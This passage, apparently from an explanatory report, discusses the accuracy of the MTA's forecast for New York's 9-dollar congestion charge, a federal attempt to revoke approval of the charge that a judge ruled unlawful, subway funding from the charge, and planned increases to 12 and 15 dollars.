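The forecast was much closer than the average in Bain's sample, but it was also easier to make, because the MTA was pricing existing roads with known traffic, while many toll-road forecasts are for roads that have not been built yet. The revenue also matters for public transport. *Work begins on $1.9 billion NYC subway upgrade* (Knapp, 2026) reports that work began in October 2026 on a 1.9-billion-dollar subway upgrade partly funded by the charge.

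Politics threatened this revenue more than any error in the traffic model did. The federal government tried to revoke its approval of the charge, but a federal judge ruled the attempt unlawful. Nessen reports that by November 2026 the same administration was offering other cities $100 million in grants for traffic measures, including congestion pricing.

New York's charge tests the forecast response to a 9-dollar charge. It doesn't test a revenue-maximising price, because the city also wants less traffic. The MTA plans to raise the charge to 12 dollars in 2028 and 15 dollars in 2031, and the forecast was accurate at 9 dollars but may be less accurate at 15.
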